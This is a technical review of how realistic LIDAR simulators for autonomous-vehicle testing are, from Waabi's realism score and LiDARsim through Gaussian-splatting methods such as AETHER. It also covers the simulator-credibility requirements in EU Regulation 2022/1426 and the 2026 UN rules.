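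In March 2025, Waabi announced that its simulator, Waabi World, was 99.7 per cent realistic. Raquel Urtasun, the company's founder and one of the researchers behind the 2023 study, explained the method. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, defines the score as

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi records a real truck and builds a digital twin of the scene. The same version of the driving software then drives a virtual truck through it in closed loop, while the other vehicles react. Waabi computes a score by comparing the two trucks' paths. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company has run many thousands of these tests, of about 20 seconds each. Urtasun told the outlet that when a truck moves forward 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres.

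Unlike the 2023 study, this method runs in closed loop, and it covers far more driving. Urtasun also argues against judging a simulator by how often the truck brakes hard or comes too close to other road users, because the same number of hard brakes can have different causes in simulation and on the road. This argument extends the finding about AP from detections to driving.

But the score can make large errors look small, because a truck at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in five seconds. If the plan discrepancies from 2023 are in metres, the base simulator's plans ended about 2 per cent of that distance apart, which would correspond to a score of about 98. Without motion blur, the score would still be about 97. A good simulator and a poor one would therefore differ by only about one point, though the comparison is rough because the 2023 figures come from open-loop plans.

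Suppose a real truck drives at 30 metres per second for 18 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² for the last two, while the virtual truck misses the hazard and continues at the same speed. They end up 10 metres apart, which is enough to determine whether there is a crash. If Waabi divides the distance between the trucks by the distance travelled and averages over the whole run, the score is still above 99.9. Averaging over thousands of mostly uneventful snippets would hide such a failure even more. The number of runs in which the two trucks made different decisions would be more informative about safety.

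The score also covers the whole simulator, including the truck's physics, computing delays and the behaviour of other drivers, so it can't show how much of the remaining error comes from the sensor model or whether two errors cancelled out. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at rival company Wayve, told TTNews that 99.7 per cent was a strong result but that its significance was unclear without technical details.

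Waabi was still citing the figure in February 2026. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that other companies do not share similar measurements, although Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build and to validate such systems. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, asked where the ground truth was.

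In a paired test, the recorded drive supplies the ground truth, so Koopman's objection is weaker here than for a simulator that developers check only against other simulated data. But the recording covers only what a real truck has already encountered. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes how the company also inserts virtual hazards into the live LIDAR and camera data of a real truck on a test track. The truck's motion and most of its surroundings are real, but the points on the virtual pedestrian or swerving car still come from a sensor model, and developers have no real recording of that hazard to compare them with.

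## Simulators rebuilt from recorded drives: LiDARsim to AETHER

The digital twins in the highway study follow an older design. In *LiDARsim*, Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a simulator from scans recorded by Uber's test cars, because they expected real shapes to give more realistic points than artists' models. Scanned shapes should avoid much of the excess occlusion that boxes cause, but the simulator contains only what the cars scanned from where they drove.

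### Scanned streets and scanned cars

LiDARsim merged scans from about three drives along each street, much as the highway study later did, but built the surfaces from small discs instead of triangles. It kept one point in every 4-centimetre cube and turned each into a disc, called a surfel, that lies flat against the surface. Each surfel stores the brightness of the recorded reflection and the distance and angle at which the sensor measured it.

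LiDARsim also includes more than 25,000 vehicles built from scans, some with open boots or bicycles on the roof. It leaves pedestrians and cyclists to future work because their bodies change shape as they move.

The simulator places these vehicles on a scanned street and casts rays at the surfels. It updates the vehicles' positions 360 times per sweep, so it includes the motion blur that had a large effect on the highway.

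Ray casting alone produced about 10 per cent more points than the real sensor, so the team trained a neural network to predict ray drop, where a pulse does not come back. The network's input is the simulated scan, arranged as a grid of 64 lasers by 2,048 directions, with the distance, angle and stored brightness for each ray. It learns from real scans of the same scenes which pulses came back, and estimates the probability that each simulated ray would return. The simulator then uses that probability to decide at random whether to keep the point.

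### What LiDARsim's experiments found

The team measured the value of each part by training vehicle detectors on 100,000 scans of each kind and testing them on real scans, with a required overlap (IoU) of 0.7.

| Training data | AP on real scans |
|---|---|
| Simulated, no ray drop | 69.2% |
| Simulated, 10% of points removed at random | 69.4% |
| Simulated, learned ray drop | 71.6% |
| Simulated, ray drop copied from the real scans | 72.3% |
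| Simulated, learned ray drop, artist-made vehicles | 65.9% |
| Real | 75.2% |

Random thinning barely helped, and Huch and colleagues later found the same on the race track. Learned ray drop closed 40 per cent of the gap to real data. Replacing the scanned vehicles with 140 artist-made models lowered the score by 5.7 points, more than twice the gain from learned ray drop.

A comparison with CARLA supports the same conclusion. Detectors trained on CARLA's LIDAR, which at the time cast rays at simple collision shapes, reached an AP of 11.5 per cent on the hardest KITTI category. When Manivasagam and colleagues took the points from the detailed models that CARLA renders, the figure rose to 42.2 per cent. Detectors trained on LiDARsim data reached 73.7 per cent, and those trained on real KITTI data reached 80.0 per cent. But LiDARsim had an advantage, because the team had built its vehicles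 for this test from KITTI recordings.

To evaluate the simulator for testing rather than training, the team ran a detector, trained only on real data, on both real scans and simulated copies of the same scenes. Its AP was 75.2 per cent on the real scans and 77.9 per cent on the simulated ones. The two sets of results agreed for 86.5 per cent of labelled vehicles, meaning the detector found the vehicle in both versions or missed it in both. About one vehicle in seven therefore had a different outcome, even though the AP scores were less than 3 points apart. With a looser required overlap of 0.5, agreement was 94.7 per cent.

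The team also ran closed-loop tests of a prototype planner in 110 scenarios where a bus hid a car that then turned into the automated vehicle's lane. The team varied the vehicle's starting speed and when the hidden car moved. The planner succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. With 110 runs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. This was an early demonstration that a planner could drive on simulated LIDAR in rebuilt streets, but the size of any bias is unknown because the team had no matching runs with real cars.

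### How neural fields and Gaussians produce a LIDAR return

A ray either hits a surfel or misses it, and each surfel stays where the noisy scan put it. Newer simulators use softer representations that a program can adjust gradually until they reproduce the recording. One is a neural field, a neural network that takes a position in space and returns how solid the scene is there. Another is Gaussian splatting, which fills the scene with up to millions of small blobs or discs that fade towards their edges, each with its own position, size, tilt and opacity.

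Both methods produce a return from a new viewpoint in much the same way:

1. Put the virtual sensor in its new position and follow each laser's ray through the scene.
2. List what lies along the ray in order of distance. For a neural field, these are sample points, and for Gaussian splatting, the blobs that the ray crosses. Each has a distance dᵢ and an opacity αᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. Give each one a weight equal to its opacity times the share of light that got past everything in front of it: wᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − α₁) · … · (1 − αᵢ₋₁).
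4. Average the distances using these weights: d = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Many systems calculate the brightness and the chance of ray drop from the same weights.

During training, the program renders the scans that the real sensor recorded, measures the errors, and adjusts the network or the blobs to reduce them. It repeats this thousands of times.

The averaging can produce false points at edges. In the earlier example with the van and the pedestrian, suppose a ray passes through the soft edge of the van at 16.5 metres, where the opacity is 0.6, and then meets the pedestrian at 20 metres, where it is 0.9. The weights are 0.6 and 0.36, and the average distance is 17.8 metres, so the simulator places a point in empty air more than 2 metres in front of the pedestrian. *Instant LiDAR* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes returns whose distances are this widely spread, which eliminates the false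 point but leaves a gap where a real sensor would have measured something.

Gaussians improve on surfels and meshes mainly because the program fits shape, brightness and ray drop directly to the recorded scans. Partial opacity can represent leaves or glass, and brightness can vary with the viewing direction. They are also much faster than neural fields, which have to run a network at many points along every ray.

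### URL-Sim: pedestrians and cyclists that move

Most Gaussian LIDAR simulators treat every moving object as rigid, which smears a walking pedestrian's legs. *URL-Sim* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models each kind of road user differently. It represents vehicles as rigid groups of discs. For pedestrians, it attaches the discs to a standard model of the human body, so they move with its joints. Cyclists have no such standard model, so a small network learns how their discs shift over time.

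Each disc has a brightness and a probability of ray drop, and both depend on the viewing direction. After the program traces the rays, another network refines the pattern of missing returns, much as in LiDARsim.

URL-Sim also limits the number of discs. Ordinary Gaussian splatting keeps adding them until memory runs out or a hard limit stops it. URL-Sim sets the number after x of N rounds as

Q(x) = B − (B − S)·(1 − x/N)²

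where S is the starting number and B the limit, here 3 million. Three quarters of the new discs therefore arrive in the first half of the rounds. The program adds them mainly where errors are large, at the edges of objects and where many rays pass.

Qian and colleagues compared URL-Sim with six earlier systems on recordings from Waymo and from KITTI-360, a later German dataset. The table includes LiDAR4D, a neural field, and LiDAR-RT, a Gaussian simulator with rigid objects. Lower Chamfer distances are better.

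| System | Chamfer distance, Waymo | Chamfer distance, KITTI-360 | Scans per second, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR4D | 0.089 | 0.193 | 0.2 |
| LiDAR-RT | 0.086 | 0.137 | 20.1 |
| URL-Sim | 0.047 | 0.091 | 17.6 |

On Waymo, modeling the moving bodies and managing the growth of the discs both contributed substantially to the gain. On KITTI-360, treating pedestrians and cyclists as rigid raised the distance only from 0.091 to 0.094, so nearly all the gain there came from better placement of the discs.

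On Waymo, the median error in measured distance is under 2 centimetres, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 6.0 metres. A small share of rays must therefore be very wrong. Errors of 30 metres in 4 per cent of all rays would be enough to produce that figure. Some of the bad rays probably missed an object that the real pulse hit, or returned a point where the real sensor recorded none. Large errors of this kind were among those that changed plans in the highway study.

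The evaluation used four short sequences from each dataset and did not test a detector or planner. Qian and colleagues held out every tenth scan for testing, so each test position lay between two positions that the program had already fitted. At 10 scans per second and a driving speed of 10 metres per second, the nearest fitted position is a metre away. They acknowledge that large changes of viewpoint may distort areas the sensor never observed.

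### What happens when the planner leaves the recorded path

If the planner changes lanes or swerves in a closed-loop test, the simulator must render scans from places the recording car never visited. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing whether software can drive around an obstacle when the recording car slowed down behind it.

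The far side of a parked car may contain no discs, so rays cast from a new position go straight through it. Discs that formed a neat surface from the recorded path may look like scattered fragments from the side. These errors can hide road users or reveal ones that should be hidden, and they are worst for planners that deviate most from the recorded path.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LiDAR-GS++*, checked this against real scans from neighbouring lanes. They rebuilt three scenes from scans recorded in one lane, then rendered scans from 3.5 metres to the side. The Chamfer distance rose from 0.112 in the recorded lane to 1.518 in the next one for LiDAR4D, and from 0.086 to 0.305 for the Gaussian simulator GS-LiDAR. It rose only from 0.079 to 0.102 for the team's own system, which adds scans from a generative model that has learned from other recordings what missing surfaces usually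 look like.

Like Nocturne's scenes, these simulators are missing the road users whom the recording car never saw. A generative model can plausibly complete the back of a parked car, but the recording doesn't show whether a child was standing behind the car.

Kang and colleagues measured the effect on a detector by rebuilding six Waymo scenes with several systems, including NVIDIA's NuRec and their own faster Instant LiDAR, and running the same detector on all the results. They tested it on scans the simulators had used as input, on held-out scans from the same path, and on scans rendered 3 metres to the left.

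| Point clouds | Vehicle AP: input | Vehicle AP: held out | Vehicle AP: 3 m left | Pedestrian AP: input | Pedestrian AP: held out | Pedestrian AP: 3 m left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.692 | 0.671 | – | 0.616 | 0.591 | – |
| NuRec | 0.569 | 0.445 | 0.247 | 0.443 | 0.250 | 0.053 |
| LiDAR-EVS | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.357 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.212 |
| Instant LiDAR | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.434 | 0.458 | 0.336 | 0.266 |

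With NuRec, the detector found almost no pedestrians when the viewpoint was 3 metres to the side of the recorded path. A planner that moved over to pass a stopped van would have received almost no pedestrian detections, and a crash would have looked like the planner's fault. The test would have favoured a planner that stayed behind the van, as the recorded driver did, because it would have received much better data.

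The simulators' ranking also reversed, with NuRec giving the best vehicle detection on its input scans but the worst off the recorded path. A tester who checked only the recorded path could therefore have picked the simulator least suited to closed-loop tests.

No real scan from the shifted position was available for comparison. Some of the drop may be genuine, because a few road users would be hidden from there. But hidden road users can't explain the differences between simulators, which all rendered the same scenes from the same position.

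### AETHER: a limit on trusted views

*AETHER* tries to separate these artefacts from real planning failures. A team at Tongji University rebuilt recorded drives as Gaussian scenes and rendered both camera images and LIDAR scans from the same Gaussians. A separate network repairs the camera images when the tested car leaves the recorded path, but it doesn't change the LIDAR scans.

The team set a limit on how far the car may stray before they stop trusting the simulated view. For each sideways offset δ, they calculated

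ρ(δ) = AP at offset δ / AP on the recorded path

using the tested software's own detector. The limit is the largest offset up to which ρ stays at 0.9 or above. UniAD kept at least 94 per cent of its AP at every offset tested, to just over 3 metres, so its limit is 3 metres. VAD kept 96 per cent at 2 metres but only 88 per cent at 3, so its limit is 2 metres. A simulation step counts as trusted if the car is within this distance and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded direction.

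The ratio compares simulated images only with other simulated images, so a simulator that was equally poor everywhere would have an unlimited trusted distance. On the recorded path, before the car moved sideways, UniAD's AP was already 30 per cent lower with rendered images (0.265) than with real ones (0.380). The *AETHER* paper reports this gap separately and states that the flag doesn't certify realism.

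When the team started UniAD 3 metres off the path, its driving score fell from 0.515 to 0.253, even though it kept most of its detections. Other parts of its perception, such as its map of the lanes, may have deteriorated. Returning to the route from 3 metres away is also harder.

There is less evidence for LIDAR. On held-out scans from another dataset, PandaSet, the rendered distances had a root-mean-square error of 2.85 metres, compared with 3.75 for the best competitor, but all of these scans came from the recorded path. Only one of the four tested driving systems, GaussianFusion, uses LIDAR. The team had no detector output from it to set a limit from, so they used UniAD's limit of 3 metres, which is based on camera images.

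GaussianFusion's plans also changed the most between real and rendered data on the recorded path, by an average of 76 centimetres, compared with 25 to 46 for the other systems. Repairing the camera images made no difference to GaussianFusion. The LIDAR might be the cause, but the experiment didn't test the two sensors separately.

### Collisions caused by replayed traffic

Many simulators replay the surrounding traffic exactly as recorded. Suppose the recorded car drove at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. If the tested planner drives at 8 metres per second, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the planner's car after 7.5 seconds.

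The Tongji team ran the four driving systems in 55 scenes, three times each with small changes to the start. They ran every episode once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic, in which vehicles follow their recorded paths but brake for whatever is in the way. This gave 656 pairs of episodes, each lasting up to 12 seconds. The table counts episodes with collisions, using the fault rule described earlier. The last column applies to reactive traffic.

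| Driving system | At fault: replayed | At fault: reactive | Not at fault: replayed | Not at fault: reactive | Trusted steps | At-fault collisions in a trusted step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 | 82% | 79% |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 | 87% | 76% |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 | 61% | 59% |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 | 82% | 51% |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 | 78% | 64% |

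Reactive traffic cut the number of collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 under replay to 9. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked hard shortly before only 6 per cent of them. A benchmark would count all 195 against the planner unless it applied a fault rule, so the size of this bias depends on the scoring.

The data don't establish the paper's further conclusion that replay undercounts the collisions planners cause. These at-fault collisions rose from 113 in replay to 139 in reactive mode, but the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. Reactive mode also adds vehicles when fewer than five are moving nearby, which could cause some extra crashes.

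Replay is especially unfair to cautious planners, because they drive more slowly than the recorded driver. Excess occlusion could make this worse, because a planner that slows down for a view blocked only in the simulator would be hit by a replayed car that can't brake.

Nobody has checked whether the reactive traffic behaves like real drivers. Its vehicles never change lanes, and they may brake more reliably than people do, so the count of 9 collisions may be too low. Recorded pedestrians followed their original paths in both modes.

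### Separating planner failures from simulator faults

The *AETHER* protocol attributes an at-fault collision to the planner only if it happens in a trusted step, and lists the others separately. This nearly eliminates the gap between VAD and UniAD. With reactive traffic, VAD had 46 at-fault collisions and UniAD had 29, but only about 23 and 22 of these happened in trusted steps.

These results don't show that VAD drives as safely as UniAD, because a planner that steers badly leaves the trusted area through its own errors, and the protocol then stops counting its crashes. The flag also records only whether the car was in the trusted area when it crashed, and the mistake that caused the crash may have come seconds earlier. A crash inside the area can therefore follow from a bad view outside it, or a crash outside from a mistake made inside.

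The result also depends on the heading limit, for which the team reports no calibration like the one for sideways distance. Most untrusted steps exceeded only this limit. Tightening it from 10 to 5 degrees cuts the share of VAD's at-fault collisions that occur in trusted steps from 51 to 35 per cent.

The team also changed one part of the simulator at a time and counted the episodes in which a collision appeared or disappeared. Repeating the same test without changes altered 5 per cent of outcomes for UniAD and 6 per cent for TransFuser. Switching off the repair of the camera images altered 10 and 15 per cent. Replacing the traffic with a few simple vehicles had a larger effect, altering 52 and 45 per cent, although this changed both the number of vehicles and their behaviour. The team didn't run the same experiment with the LIDAR.

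### Other evidence from closed-loop tests

Other recent systems provide parts of what closed-loop LIDAR testing needs. Zeng and colleagues at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, connected a Gaussian simulator for cameras and LIDAR to separate traffic and vehicle simulators, and demonstrated closed-loop tests in several high-risk scenarios. Their recordings are proprietary, which makes the work hard for others to repeat.

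Che, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Into the LidarVerse*, replace scene-by-scene fitting with a generative model. The model keeps a 3D memory of the recorded scans, fills in what they lack and produces 11 scans per second on one processor, slightly faster than a typical real sensor. They argue that systems fitted to a single scene tend to fit the recorded path too closely, and they present their model as a basis for future closed-loop simulation.

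Waabi's realism score comes from closed-loop drives but doesn't isolate the LIDAR's effect. Recordings like those of Chen and colleagues seem to allow a more specific test. A tester could give a planner the real scan from the neighbouring lane, then the rendered one, and measure how much the two plans differ. Repeating this at each moment of a lane change would show how much of the planner's behaviour off the recorded path comes from the simulated LIDAR.

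## Type approval: what EU and UN rules ask of a simulated sensor

Before a manufacturer can sell a new vehicle model in the European Union, a national authority has to approve the design, a procedure called type approval. The rules for vehicles that drive without a human driver are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers may use simulated tests as evidence, but they have to show that the simulator is credible. Part 4 of Annex III explains how.

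The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or between two fixed points, and automated valet parking. So far, manufacturers have been able to register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for valet parking, as a step towards approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers. It did not change Part 4.

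### What the manufacturer has to show

Accuracy is one of five properties in Part 4. The others are what the simulator can do and the risks of using it, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the planned tests. The manufacturer sets out the evidence in a "simulation handbook".

The manufacturer first states the purpose and scope. It describes the whole toolchain, the objective of the tests and how the results will support the safety claims, and lists the scenarios used for validation with their limits. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), non-binding guidance from the Commission's research service, gives a four-level scale for the role of simulation. The scale runs from simulation that only helps engineers during development and does not count towards approval to simulation that replaces physical tests.

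The regulation also covers the simulator's assumptions and known limits. It uses "abstraction" to mean leaving out irrelevant detail, on the assumption that this "shall not significantly affect the intended uses of the simulation tool". Representing a car as a box is an abstraction. The manufacturer has to justify it, explain how it limits the simulator, and show that the remaining difference from reality is acceptable for the test objective.

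The manufacturer then checks that the software correctly implements its own models. This step includes a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to find those that affect the results most.

Validation compares the simulator with the real world. The regulation's examples of suitable measures include detection rates, positions over time and the moment when braking begins. The manufacturer, not the European Commission, defines how closely the simulator must match the real world during its own analysis, and then shows that the simulator meets that requirement.

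Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the input data, the parameters and the structure of the models, and calculates how it affects the results. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add safety margins. The regulation separates random variation, which testers can only estimate, from uncertainty they can reduce by learning more, such as that caused by a box with the wrong shape.

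How much of this work a tool needs depends on how serious an error would be and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest.

### The passage on sensor models

Part 4 mentions sensor models only in its list of ways to validate a toolchain. One option is to validate subsystem models, such as those of radar, lidar and camera sensors. Another is to validate the sensor system, defined as the "sensor model together with the environment model". A third adds influences from the vehicle model.

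The manufacturer may choose "one or more" of the options, so the regulation doesn't always require a separate check of the sensor model. Part 4 also doesn't mention ray casting, bounding boxes or occlusion.

The more specific 2024 guidance adopts the three fidelity classes of Schlager and colleagues. It puts an object list filtered by field of view and occlusion in the lowest class. Ciuffo and colleagues write that where perception plays a critical role, validation "shall rely on the highest fidelity modelling approaches".

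The guidance describes two ways to validate a LIDAR model. "Explicit" validation compares the simulated points with real ones. "Implicit" validation runs the perception software on both and compares the objects it finds.

Some of the suggested explicit measures could miss excess occlusion. One divides the number of occupied cells in the simulated data by the number in the real data. If a simulated box hides 20 occupied cells of a parked car and adds 20 false ones elsewhere, the ratio is still a perfect 1. Another averages the distance from each point in one point cloud to the nearest point in the other. If the average is taken over the simulated points, a child missing from the simulation has no effect on it.

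A test can use a real vehicle without testing its sensors. Ciuffo and colleagues describe tests in which a real car drives on a track among virtual road users. The simulator typically sends the car an object list, which bypasses the sensors and the detector.

### What the authority checks

The authority has to assess the manufacturer's documents and "may carry out physical tests of the complete integrated tool", so it can accept a simulator without testing it. A later addendum to the guidance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), describes the authority's role as judging whether the evidence is correct and complete, partly by checking samples of it.

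The authority must also verify selected vehicle functions on a track and check the vehicle's behaviour in real traffic. The regulation's test scenarios for parking facilities include a pedestrian target that is hidden at first and then crosses the vehicle's path at 5 km/h. Repeating this test in simulation and comparing the results could expose an occlusion error in the simulator.

### The UN rules in December 2026

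On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. There are two sets because countries belong to different agreements.

One of the UN rules is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It doesn't automatically become national law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each member country is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

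The other is a UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, under an agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives members six months to object, until about 30 January 2027. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of members object.

Under these rules, a manufacturer has to run a safety management system, monitor its vehicles after launch and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft also requires manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of their simulation toolchains, track tests and road tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety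 case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

What the rules require of an individual sensor model may depend on a separate guidance document, which was still under revision in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the group working on testing decided not to add guidance on how to judge criticality because it could not agree on any of the proposed options.

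The European Commission has also proposed letting assessors run their confirmatory tests in simulation, as long as the tests are within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If an assessor used the manufacturer's simulator, a faulty sensor model could affect both the original evidence and the check on it.

### An illustration: the child behind the waiting car

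In this invented case, a manufacturer wants EU approval for a driverless shuttle. It has tested the shuttle's planner in a simulator that represents cars as boxes and gives the planner a list of visible road users. As in the earlier example, a child walks behind a waiting car. The table shows what the manufacturer might put in the handbook.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer would document or compare |
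|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | The simulator tests when the planner brakes for people who emerge from behind cars, at speeds up to 36 km/h. It does not test the detector. |
| Assumptions and limits | A car is as tall over its bonnet as over its roof. A road user is visible if one ray gets through. |
| Sensitivity analysis | How the braking point changes with the height of the box, the height of the sensor and the positions of the car and child. |
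| Validation | Repeated track runs with a real car, a child-sized dummy and the shuttle's own LIDAR, each copied in simulation. The comparison covers when the dummy first becomes visible, when the detector finds it, when braking begins and where the shuttle stops. |
| Uncertainty | Results with one box, with two boxes and with a detailed 3D model of the car, and the effect of errors in the measured positions. |
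| Limits on use | The situations in which the results count as evidence, for example only behind vans, whose shape is close to a box. |

The sensitivity analysis could easily miss the problem, because a manufacturer that tried only small changes would conclude that the height of the box hardly matters. In the earlier calculation, the child came into view after 0.55 seconds, and the shuttle stopped 1.2 metres short of the child's path. Lowering the 1.5-metre box by 5 per cent changes nothing, because the child is still hidden for the first 0.55 seconds. Lowering it by 10 per cent lets the sensor see the top of the child's head after about 0.1 seconds, and the shuttle stops 5.7 metres short.

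The track runs would show whether the real LIDAR and detector find the child over the bonnet. If the manufacturer adjusts the boxes to match these runs, it should validate them with other cars and positions, since Ciuffo and colleagues advise against using the same scenarios for both calibration and validation.

Choosing a safety margin is harder, because the box can make the test too strict for one planner and too easy for a more cautious one. The manufacturer would therefore have to run the comparison with the planner it wants approved.

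An authority that followed the 2024 guidance might accept this simulator for finding risky situations, but probably not as a replacement for track tests, because the simulator's sensor model is in the lowest fidelity class and detecting the child is a critical part of the test.

### Each component or the whole toolchain

The regulation lets manufacturers validate individual models, the whole toolchain or both. The Darmstadt group starts with the sensor model, while Waabi's realism score covers the whole simulator.

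The main argument for testing the whole toolchain is that the toolchain produces the evidence used for approval. Ciuffo and colleagues add that a simulator built from validated parts can still give wrong results if the parts don't work together correctly. Testing the whole toolchain also shows whether an error in the simulated points affects the planner's decisions.

The argument for testing components is that manufacturers will use the simulator in situations where they have no real data. Ciuffo and colleagues argue that knowing how each model behaves makes the simulator's results in those situations more credible, and they consider both kinds of validation necessary for "maximum credibility".

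The shuttle example shows how a test of the whole toolchain can mislead. Suppose the real detector needs 0.5 seconds to recognise a child who is visible only over a bonnet. The real shuttle then brakes after 0.5 seconds and the simulated one after 0.55. These times are close only because the simulator makes two errors that nearly cancel. It leaves out the detector's delay, and it treats the child as hidden for too long. If the manufacturer later cuts the detector's delay to 0.1 seconds, the real shuttle will brake much earlier, but the simulated one will still brake after 0.55.

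Testing everything both ways is expensive, though, and it isn't always clear how to divide a toolchain. A practitioner quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International says the industry still needs to understand "which pieces can be tested separately to reduce complexity".

### Whether fixed thresholds are possible

Ciuffo and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to set meaningful measures and acceptance thresholds for every kind of virtual test, because toolchains differ so much. They recommend judging credibility according to risk. They suggest rating each part of the evidence on scales borrowed from NASA, which mostly run from 0 to 4. On the validation scale, level 2 means most of the key outputs agree with the comparison data, and level 3 means all of them do. Someone still has to decide how close the outputs must be to count as agreeing.

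The case for fixed thresholds is that they would make approvals comparable. Under the current rules, two manufacturers could use the same box-based sensor model, set different limits for its error, and both pass. The regulation suggests no threshold for the simulator, although it does suggest a safety threshold of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for the vehicle, which manufacturers may replace with another measure.

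Regulators are still discussing how to use virtual testing in vehicle approval. France reported on a May 2026 workshop on the subject, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement.

A threshold also has to apply to the right measure. In the highway experiments, a limit on the difference in average precision would have favoured the simulator with the larger plan discrepancy. Occlusion may be easier to standardise than most sensor effects, because the *MR-LiDAR* results suggest that it depends mainly on geometry. Regulators could define a few standard scenes, such as a child behind a parked car, and limit how much earlier or later the child may appear in simulation than on the track.
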